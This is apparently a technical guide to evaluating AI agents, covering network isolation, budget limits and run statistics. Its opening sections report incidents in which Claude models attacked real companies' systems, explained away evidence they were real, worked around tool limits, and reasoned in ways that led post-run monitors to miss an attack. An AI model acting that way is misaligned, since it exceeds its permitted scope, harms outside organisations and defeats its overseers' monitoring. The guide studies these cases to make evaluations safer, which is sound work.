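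Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The models were told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the environment. A January run came to light in August, in records that the first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs in four incidents.

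The other three incidents began in different ways. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching a fictional company, found a real one with the same name and attacked it, gaining access to several hundred rows of customer or business data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed in about an hour. An internal research model could not reach its fictional target, searched about 9,000 other targets and broke into a real company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

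Anthropic at first blamed these events mainly on faults in the harness and how it was operated, because the models had received false information. Its September assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, was more critical of the models, finding that they had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had kept pursuing the task despite the risk of harm.

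Anthropic got part of the evidence by restarting Opus 4.7 at points in its log, with small changes to the text it saw, and counting how often the model went on to interact with the real company.

| Change to the log | Interacted with the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, almost always only to read |
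| A forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Telling this agent what it was allowed to attack therefore mattered much more than showing it that the target was real. An evaluator should list the permitted systems in the instructions and keep the wording identical across runs, because the wording can change the result. The network still needs to be closed, even with these instructions. In similar experiments, Mythos 5 continued its attack until it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

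The false label also invalidated the runs as measurements. They were meant to test whether a model could break into a particular fictional network, but the agents spent hours on real targets of unknown difficulty. Their successes and failures are therefore weak evidence about the intended task, and their scores are not comparable with those from runs where the network was closed. The error can also go unnoticed for months. The January incident surfaced seven months later, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

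Checking the actual connections would have been a fairly easy precaution. Anthropic says that testing every path to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the runs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Monitoring should cover network traffic as well as what the agent writes. When Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its new monitors that block actions during a run caught such behaviour reliably. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had described these live monitors in August.

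Live access also caused problems outside attack exercises. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported cases in which Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, or worked around the limits of its tool for fetching pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. According to a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), most of the cases involved ordinary tasks such as web searches and filling in forms, and Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its safeguards. Evaluators of repair agents therefore have the same reason to close the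 network as evaluators of attack agents.

### What simulated reruns can show

After the incidents, both organisations rebuilt the situations as simulations, where an agent could misbehave without affecting anyone. In Anthropic's version, the agent could solve the task only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had reasoned that the situation was fake in some way, which was true of the simulation but not of the original incidents.

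The percentages are hard to interpret because an agent that recognises a simulation may behave differently on a real network. Anthropic notes that messages from simulated people can reveal the simulation because they read like a language model's output. It also warns that its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment.

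Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give such results more weight in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study from AISI. In their replicas, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing it was in a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems the better policy for deciding whether to trust an agent with a connection, since the agents in the real incidents gave the same excuse. But the 82% figure is still not an estimate of how often the model would cause harm on a live network.

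Newer models will not necessarily make open connections safe. Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests, but in September AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI (2026) concludes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

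### Replacing the internet

An agent on a closed network can't download a missing tool, read a vendor's manual or look up a recently published flaw, as a real engineer or attacker could, so its score may understate what it could do with a connection. AISI had originally allowed access so that agents could download missing tools. But closing the network also stops the agent from looking up published solutions.

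Evaluators can put much of the material useful to an agent inside the testbed. A local copy of a software repository, frozen on a stated date, lets the agent install tools and gives every run the same versions. It should allow downloads but refuse uploads, so that nothing the agent tries to publish can reach the real repository or a later run. Manuals and lists of known vulnerabilities can go on an internal web server. As these copies age, the evaluator has to choose between updating them, which changes the test, and leaving them alone, which makes the test gradually less like current work.

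Services that respond to the agent are harder to replace. A recording works only for requests that someone recorded, so an agent that phrases a request differently gets an error. An imitated service, like those in ContractBench, can handle new requests, but only in ways its developers wrote into it. It may accept steps in an order that the real service would reject. Developers can check for this by using a script, rather than the agent, to send the same harmless requests to both services and compare the replies.

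If a task needs something from outside the testbed, a filter at the testbed's edge can allow specific requests to specific addresses and block the rest. The filter should run on a machine that the agent cannot log in to. Even a permitted website may let the agent post messages or store files, so the evaluator has to approve actions as well as addresses.

For low-risk tasks, an evaluator could measure how much isolation hurts an agent's performance by running the same set of route repairs once with frozen manuals and once with filtered, read-only access to the vendors' current pages. A large difference would mean that the frozen collection lacks something the agent needs, and the evaluator could use the log of requested pages to find what to add.

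## Setting limits on time and tokens

An agent that cannot repair a route may keep trying indefinitely, and every extra hour costs money and delays the next reset, so evaluators set a time or token limit for each run. The Cochise runs of January 2025, for example, were limited to two hours each, and the agent still had leads to pursue at the end of all six.

An evaluator learns less from a run that reaches its limit than from one in which the agent wrongly declares the job finished. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) defines T as the number of interactions an agent needs to succeed, with T = ∞ if it never would, and C as the point at which the run stops. If the run stops without success, the evaluator knows only that T > C, which statisticians call a right-censored outcome. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that needed 101 steps and an agent that would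 never have succeeded leave the same record.

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that over half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because time ran out. The share ranged from 18% to 68%, depending on the harness.

But an agent that reaches the limit may not have been close to succeeding. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit the token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems, but a much larger budget barely improved its success rate.

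### What to limit

An evaluator can limit steps, clock time, tokens or money, and each choice suits some agents better than others.

| Limit on | Favours agents that | Does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Do a lot in each step, such as checking 20 routers with one script | How long or expensive a step is |
| Clock time | Run on fast servers and seldom wait | How much the agent spends |
| Tokens | Write little and keep a short history | Time spent waiting for tools or routers |
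| Money | Use cheap models | How long the repair takes |

A step limit can affect some models much more than others. When *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, raised the limit from 20 steps to 40, Claude Opus 5 gained only 1.8 percentage points, because it had almost never needed all 20. Gemini 3.5 Flash had hit the lower limit in 89% of its rounds, and its success rate rose from 3% to 13%. Even with 40 steps, it ran out in 44% of rounds, often after rereading files or repeating commands.

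Changing the kind of limit can affect results even more. In *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use phone apps, Agent-S2 was among the best agents under a step limit but solved no tasks under a token limit, while M3A kept 46% of its performance.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) limited clock time rather than steps because one step could be a quick look at a file or the retraining of a model. They rejected a token limit because running code took up most of the time. Network repair has a similar problem, since waiting for routers to settle uses few tokens but keeps a branch office offline.

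Clock time also depends on the speed of the provider's servers. To compare the agents themselves more fairly, *cua-speedrun* (2026) recalculates its results as if every model generated 100 tokens a second, then adds the time each model's tools actually took.

Token limits need a precise definition, because a harness usually resends the whole history to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the history is 100,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has processed about 5 million. Providers often charge less for input they have recently processed and cached. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) therefore gives cached input a tenth of the weight of new input, and output twice the weight of new input. A limit of 5 million tokens allows far more work under this rule than if all tokens counted equally.

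Many evaluators combine limits, in which case the log should record which one ended the run. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) allows 250 steps and two hours, and counts a run that exceeds the time limit as unresolved. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) allows at least 1.5 times as long as its slowest model needs to use its full output allowance, so that slow hardware should rarely decide the result. It separately reports runs that the time limit ended.

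### Two agents that change places

Suppose two agents, Quick and Thorough, each attempt the same route repair 20 times, with a limit of 10 million tokens per run. The invented results below show how many of each agent's runs had succeeded by each of four points.

| Tokens used per run | Quick | Thorough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8 (40%) | 2 (10%) |
| 2 million | 10 (50%) | 6 (30%) |
| 5 million | 11 (55%) | 12 (60%) |
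| 10 million | 11 (55%) | 16 (80%) |

Quick is 20 percentage points better than Thorough if the evaluator stops runs at 2 million tokens, but 25 points worse if the limit is 10 million.

Prices can reverse the ranking again. If Quick's tokens cost $1 per million and Thorough's cost $5, a limit of $10 per run buys 10 million tokens for Quick and 2 million for Thorough. Quick then leads 55% to 30%. At $50 per run, Thorough reaches 80%, but the test didn't cover the 50 million tokens that $50 would buy for Quick.

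Buchanan and colleagues found that, at Terminal-Bench's standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with the simpler Terminus-2. Most of the gap disappeared when both had up to 32 times as long. Codex was mainly faster, which matters to someone waiting for a repair but is not the same as being able to solve more tasks.

### Drawing the curve

The evaluator needs only one set of runs to fill in the whole table, provided that the harness records how much each run had used when it succeeded. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, calculate the curve in this way. For runs that either succeed or fail, their formula amounts to:

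S(b) = (number of runs that succeeded using b tokens or fewer) / (number of all runs)

A plot of S(b) against b rises at each success. A logarithmic scale for b makes small and large budgets easier to see together. The same method works for time, and *AlphaDiana* (2026) used it to re-score one set of attempts at 17 lower time limits.

Re-scoring assumes that the agent would have acted the same way under the lower limit. An agent with a stated budget of 10 million tokens may spend the first million on checks that it would skip with a budget of 2 million. If the harness shows the agent its remaining budget, the evaluator should confirm at least one point on the curve with separate runs at that limit.

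Success also needs a careful definition. McFadyen and colleagues count a run as successful if any submitted answer is correct, even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of their benchmarks. For a network repair, it is safer to record a success when the agent declares the job finished and the scorer confirms it.

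To check whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compare the success rate y at the highest limit, B, with the rate at half that limit:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget, and anything below 1 is treated as weak growth. Quick's result is 0. Thorough's is (80 − 60)/0.301, or about 66, so it could probably reach well above 80% with more tokens.

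### What AISI found

For years, larger budgets made little difference in AISI's cyber tests because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reported that this changed with models released from November 2025 onwards. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both older and newer models improved as budgets grew, but the newer ones kept improving for longer.

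About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Some of these late solutions may have been luck, because AISI made few attempts at each task, and it cautions that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, and every run cost less than $60.

AISI also found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 10 million to 50 million tokens would then help about as much as going from 2 million to 10 million, but use five times as many tokens. The trend must end eventually because no agent can exceed 100%, but McFadyen and colleagues report that all ten models on AISI's cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

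Results in other subjects were mixed. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. On HealthBench, a medical test, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. Terminal-Bench gained only 1.3 points between 7.3 million and 10 million tokens. This need not contradict Buchanan and colleagues, because 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median task allows 15 minutes.

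The cyber results are also limited as evidence about real networks because AISI's harness reported whether the agent had completed the task, and the agent could use that feedback to decide whether to keep trying. An agent repairing a route can often check its work by sending a message, but it is much harder for an agent to check that it has found every weakness in a company's network.

An evaluator can also split a large budget into several short runs instead of one long one. Splitting 10 million tokens across ten attempts raised the chance of at least one success on Terminal-Bench from 66% to 72%, and newer models generally gained less from splitting. On a network, the evaluator must reset the environment before every attempt. Someone who plans to use the agent on a live network can't reset it, so the single long run is the more relevant test for them.

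### Longer tasks need more tokens

In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the tokens that agents needed with the time a skilled person would need. It covered 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks. For each task, AISI took the cheapest successful run by any model. The relationship was a power law:

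tokens ≈ a × (human time)ᵇ

Here a is a constant and b is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens, with considerable variation around the trend. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found a similar pattern on programming puzzles, with most exponents below 1.

AISI's figures call for caution for two reasons. First, the comparison includes only tasks that some agent solved, so it omits long tasks that need more tokens than anyone allowed. This could make the exponent look smaller than it is. Second, AISI illustrates the trend by saying that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and week-long work takes billions, which does not fit its own exponent. A week has about 10,000 minutes, so even with an exponent of 1.0, week-long work would take only tens of millions of tokens.

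Despite these problems, it is probably still true that a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI measures the effect with the 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human time, that a model completes with 80% probability. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain because it exceeds the 12 hours AISI had given in May for the longest task in the suite.

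A low limit still has advantages. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* used a limit of 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, the newest models solved so many tasks that AISI could not calculate a horizon. But the limit affects the measured trend as well as the level. Across the past year's models, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

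### Runs that stop for unrelated reasons

Sometimes a run stops before its limit because the host computer fails. The simplest remedy is to repeat the run, but that may be too expensive if it failed after 40 hours. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to handle patients who leave a study early, lets the evaluator use the completed part of the run.

Suppose an agent makes ten runs with a limit of 10 million tokens. Four succeed, after 1, 2, 4 and 7 million tokens. Host failures stop two others at 3 and 5 million, and the remaining four reach the limit. The Kaplan–Meier method, which *Too much information* (2022) applies to logic-solving programs, multiplies the chances of not succeeding at each point where a success occurred:

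chance of no success by b = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the number of runs that succeeded at that point, and nᵢ is the number still going just before it.

| Tokens used | Runs still going | Successes | Chance of no success so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 million | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 million | 7 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 7 million | 5 | 1 | 0.55 |

The estimated success rate at 10 million tokens is therefore 45%. Counting the two interrupted runs as failures would give 40%. Leaving them out would give 50%, which is probably too high because host failures are more likely to interrupt long runs than quick successes.

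The method assumes that the reason a run stops is unrelated to how soon the agent would have succeeded. This assumption fails if a researcher stops runs that look hopeless, or if the agent's own commands overload the host and end the run. An agent that gives up after 2 million tokens has ended its own run, so the run should count as "still going" until the limit. Removing it earlier would treat the agent as if it might still have succeeded.

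### Choosing and reporting the limit

The right limit depends on who will use the result. An operator who must restore service within 30 minutes should set a 30-minute limit, even if the agent would succeed after three hours. An evaluator who wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do needs a budget large enough for the success rate to level off.

The task has to be possible within the limit. Buchanan and colleagues fixed tasks with tight limits by allowing at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and scorer needed. For a network repair this is only a minimum, because an agent has to find the fault, whereas the reference script was written with its location already known.

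Irregular's cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, helps to find a sensible upper limit. In the March study, it fell at first as the budget grew, because more runs succeeded, and later rose as the extra tokens went to runs that were making no progress. Raising the budget beyond the point where cost per success is lowest can still reveal new abilities, but each success becomes more expensive.

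Readers often cannot tell what limit applied to a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on their benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit. A useful report on Thorough would say that it solved 16 of 20 runs within 10 million tokens each, counting input, output and cached tokens equally. It would add that three of the four failures reached the limit and that in the fourth, Thorough falsely claimed success. It would also give the average number of tokens used, because *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) points out that an agent may stop long before it reaches its limit.

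Evaluators who can afford long runs should publish the whole curve of performance against budget. They should compare agents at equal cost as well as at an equal number of steps, and report the prices they used and the date, because a later price cut changes how many tokens the same money buys.

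## How many runs to make and how to state the uncertainty

In spring 2026, AISI tested two versions of one model on a cyber range called The Last Ones. The earlier version completed the range in 3 of 10 runs and the later one in 6 of 10. Two equally good versions could easily differ this much in so few runs, so the apparent doubling of the success rate is weak evidence of improvement. All 20 runs used the same network, so they also give little evidence of how either version would do on a different one.

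### Three in ten and six in ten

The Last Ones is a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development, completed the range in 6 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

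A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For a success rate, the Clopper–Pearson method captures it in at least 95%, however few the runs. For 3 successes in 10 runs, it gives an interval of 7% to 65%. An agent with a true success rate at the lower limit would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of ten-run experiments, and an agent at the upper limit would succeed three or fewer times in only 2.5%. For 6 successes in 10 runs, the interval is 26% to 88%.

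Fisher's exact test compares the two versions. Given nine successes in 20 runs, it calculates how often randomly splitting the runs into two groups of ten would divide the successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. This happens 37% of the time (p = 0.37), far above the conventional 5% threshold. But ten runs per version make a very weak test, so this result doesn't show that the versions are equally good. Even if the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the test would detect the difference in only about 12% of such experiments.

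The chance of detecting a real difference is the test's power, and evaluators usually aim for 80%. The number of runs that each agent needs is roughly:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold and 0.84 to 80% power. For rates of 30% and 60%, the formula gives about 40 runs each. Fisher's test is more conservative and would need nearly 50. Smaller differences take many more runs to detect, with about 385 each needed to distinguish 50% from 60%.

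Advice based on task suites can understate how many runs are needed on a single network. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs per agent are enough to detect a difference of two percentage points, but each of their runs is a full pass through 500 coding tasks. The average score over those tasks typically varies by only about 1.5 points between passes. A single attempt on a network either succeeds or fails, so its standard deviation can be as high as 50 points. Detecting a two-point difference on one network could therefore take nearly 10,000 runs per agent.

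If an agent fails all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%, and it would take 72 failures in a row to bring that upper limit down to 5%. But a single genuine success is enough to show that an agent can do something. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, an AISI range that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 runs. This showed that a model could complete the range, but 3 of 10 against 0 of 10 would be weak evidence of a difference in success rates (p = 0.21).

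### Intervals for small samples

Many evaluators calculate a confidence interval with a simpler formula, where p is the observed success rate and n the number of runs:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated results whose true success rates they knew. With 100 results, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer results they contained it even less often. When every run has the same outcome, the formula wrongly gives an interval of zero width. An agent that fails ten times out of ten is then treated as if its success rate were known to be exactly 0%.

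Two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval, did well in the simulations. The Wilson interval replaces the observed rate in the formula with the candidate true rate. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which states how plausible each success rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior that treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide for routine use because it usually covers the true rate more often than the stated 95%.

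| Result | Simple formula | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% | 11% to 61% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% | 31% to 83% |

The main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same distribution the method assumes. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian method generally did no worse than the simple formula and often did better. For a single success rate, the choice among the last three columns matters much less than the number of runs.

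A Bayesian analysis can also estimate the probability that one agent is better than another. With the same prior for both Mythos Preview checkpoints, there is about a 90% chance that the newer one has the higher success rate on The Last Ones. This is compatible with the p-value of 0.37 from Fisher's test, which is the probability of results at least this extreme if the checkpoints were equally good. The 90% figure assumes that the two success rates are not exactly equal and that knowing one would not help predict the other. Someone who expected two versions of one model to perform similarly would use a different prior and get a figure closer to 50%.

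### What the number of steps adds

Most of AISI's runs did not complete The Last Ones, and a success rate does not distinguish a run that stopped at step 30 from one that stopped at step 3. AISI therefore also reports the average number of steps completed. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 of 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, averaged 16 and did not complete all the steps in any of its ten runs.

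Mythos Preview's ten runs averaged 22 steps, for a total of 220. The three complete runs account for 96 of these, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. About four-fifths of Mythos Preview's lead in average steps therefore came from the three complete runs. This suggests that Mythos Preview sometimes got past an obstacle that stopped Opus 4.6, and otherwise got about equally far.

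The average of 22 steps is uncertain. Even if all seven failed runs had stopped at the same step, the ten step counts would have a standard deviation of about 6.9, giving a 95% interval for the average of about 17 to 27 steps. The interval would be wider if the failed runs stopped at different steps. Steps also differ in difficulty, so getting from step 16 to step 22 may be a large or small achievement.

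AISI's chart shows a band from the worst run to the best for each model, which is not a confidence interval. Extra runs can widen this band but never narrow it, whereas they usually narrow a confidence interval. AISI made 15 runs each with Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex up to 10 million tokens, but only five each up to 100 million, so their bands can shrink at 10 million because fewer runs remain. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had ten runs each over the whole range. Publishing the step count of every run would let readers calculate confidence intervals.

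### One success in several, or success every time

An attacker who can try again needs only one success, while an operator may need an agent to succeed every time. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If an agent succeeds on each independent run with probability p = 0.6, it has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs (pass@5) but only about an 8% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). An evaluator who reports only one of these measures should explain why it fits the intended use.

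Evaluators don't know p, and have to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues use the following formulas for a task with c successes in m runs, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Pass@k and pass^k are calculated over every possible set of k runs drawn from the m runs made. Pass@k is the share of sets with at least one success, and pass^k is the share in which every run succeeds. For 6 successes in 10 runs, pass@5 is 100%, because there are only four failures and any five runs must include a success. Pass^5 is 2.4%, because only 6 of the 252 possible sets contain five successes.

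These estimates are correct on average but very rough for a single network. If the true success rate is in the interval from 26% to 88%, pass@5 is between 78% and almost 100%, while pass^5 is between 0.1% and 52%. Ten runs are thus enough to conclude that an attacker who can try five times with this agent would probably get in, but far too few to tell whether an operator could rely on it to succeed five times in a row.

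With several tasks, evaluators should calculate both measures for each task and then average them, because calculating them from the overall success rate can give badly wrong results. For example, DeepSWE-preview's average success rate of 34.4% on the coding tasks would imply a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of about 0.5%. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others. Repeated attempts help much less when most failures come from tasks that the agent can't do at all.

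Pass@k is a suitable measure for an attacker only if a failed attempt does not make the next one harder. In a test, the evaluator resets the network between runs. On a real network, a failed attack may lock an account or alert the staff, so pass@5 probably overstates what five real attempts would achieve. For an operator who can't retry, the relevant measures are pass@1 for a single outage and pass^k for the chance that the agent handles all of the next k outages. A failed repair may also leave the network in a worse state for the next attempt.

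### More runs or more networks

Even a thousand runs on The Last Ones would measure only how well an agent attacks that one testbed. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because the test questions are only a sample. In NIST's data from 22 language models, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

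The same distinction applies to networks. Suppose an evaluator tests an agent k times on each of n networks, chosen at random from the kind of network that matters. The variance of the average success rate is:

Var = B/n + W/(nk)

B is the variance of the agent's true success rate across networks. W is the average variance between runs on the same network. The standard error is the square root of Var, and it is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average for all such networks.

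For example, B = 0.04 and W = 0.16 would fit an agent that succeeds in about 72% of runs overall, with success rates that typically differ by 20 percentage points between networks.

| Networks | Runs on each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.07 |

Spreading 40 runs over ten networks cuts the standard error by more than half. Making ten times as many runs on one network hardly changes it, because repeats reduce only the second term, and the first falls only when the evaluator adds networks. The evaluator can't estimate B from one network, and so can't calculate how uncertain the general result is.

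The first term disappears if only that one network matters, as when a company tests an agent on an exact copy of its own network. Forty runs then give a standard error of 0.06, which may be good enough. The first term remains when a government institute uses a range to judge the danger to companies in general.

By the formula alone, one run on each of many networks is always best for a fixed number of runs. In practice, a new network usually costs much more than another run. If preparing a network costs C and each run costs c, the best number of runs per network for a fixed budget is:

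k = √((W/B) × (C/c))

With the values above, if each network takes as many resources as 25 runs, the evaluator should make ten runs on each network. The networks also have to differ in the ways that matter, unlike NetArena's routing tasks, which all have a single router.

AISI's estimates of how long a cyber task the best models can complete have a similar problem, because they depend on only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI cautions that a larger set could include long tasks that are easier or harder for models. Running the same six tasks more times would not remove this uncertainty.

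Exact repeats also hold the wording of the task fixed. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) reword each instruction in several ways without changing its meaning and compare what the agent does. For a repair test, an evaluator could write ten versions of the ticket and use each in a few runs.

### Measuring how much results depend on the task

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

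ICC = B / (B + W)

The ICC is 1 if an agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest, and 0 if it has the same chance of success on every task. In the example above, it is 0.04/0.20, or 0.2.

For an estimate that applies to networks in general, k runs on each of n networks provide as much information as nk / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC) independent runs, where ICC is the intraclass correlation between runs on the same network. At an ICC of 0.2, 40 runs are equivalent to 25 independent runs if they are spread evenly over ten networks, but to fewer than five if they are all on one network.

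Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the ICC of agents that answer questions by searching the web. The agents used models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. Each agent attempted each question 64 times. The questions came from GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty, and FRAMES, which requires agents to combine facts from several documents. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published figures.

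| Questions | ICC, GPT-4o | ICC, GPT-5 | W, GPT-4o | W, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| GAIA level 2 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| GAIA level 3 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| FRAMES | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

These ICCs are much higher than the 0.2 in the example, so repeated runs added even less precision. GPT-4o made 3,392 attempts at the 53 questions of level 1 and succeeded in 22.7%. If the attempts had been independent, the 95% interval would be ±1.4 percentage points. The published interval is ±8.7 points because it reflects the small number of questions.

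Mustahsan and colleagues overstate what the ICC shows when they also treat it as a measure of an agent's consistency and argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. On level 3, the ICC doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which they describe as a dramatic improvement in consistency, but W, the variance between runs on the same question, also doubled. GPT-4o failed quite consistently, with a success rate of 6.6%, while GPT-5 succeeded in 44.2% of attempts and often got different results on the same question. An agent that succeeded in 95% of runs on every network would have an ICC of 0, even though most operators would be very happy with it. Evaluators who want to report consistency should also publish W or pass^k.

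Estimating the ICC also takes many runs. For GPT-4o on level 3, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two attempts per question to 0.30 with 64. At least part of the fall comes from calculating B from each question's average score. With two attempts, luck still affects that average a lot, which makes the questions look more different than they are. Subtracting W/k from the estimate of B corrects for this. Mustahsan and colleagues found that the ICC stabilized after 8 to 16 attempts per question on the easier levels and after about 32 on the hardest.

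### Analysing several networks together

When an agent makes the same number of runs on each network, an easy way to get a fair standard error is to average the runs on each network, then divide the standard deviation of those averages by √n, where n is the number of networks. This includes both terms of the variance formula and avoids counting 40 runs on four networks as 40 independent results.

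A bootstrap can also estimate the uncertainty, by drawing new samples from the existing results, with repetition allowed, and measuring how much the average changes from sample to sample. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that drawing only individual runs greatly understates the uncertainty. It recommends drawing scenarios first, then the settings within each scenario, and then the runs. AISI draws both tasks and runs for its estimates of task length.

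Bootstrapping cannot make up for testing on too few networks. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals were too narrow for small samples. So were intervals based on standard errors that account for grouped questions, which Evan Miller had recommended for language-model tests in 2024. Of the methods they tried on grouped questions, only a Bayesian one that modelled the groups gave reliable intervals for small samples.

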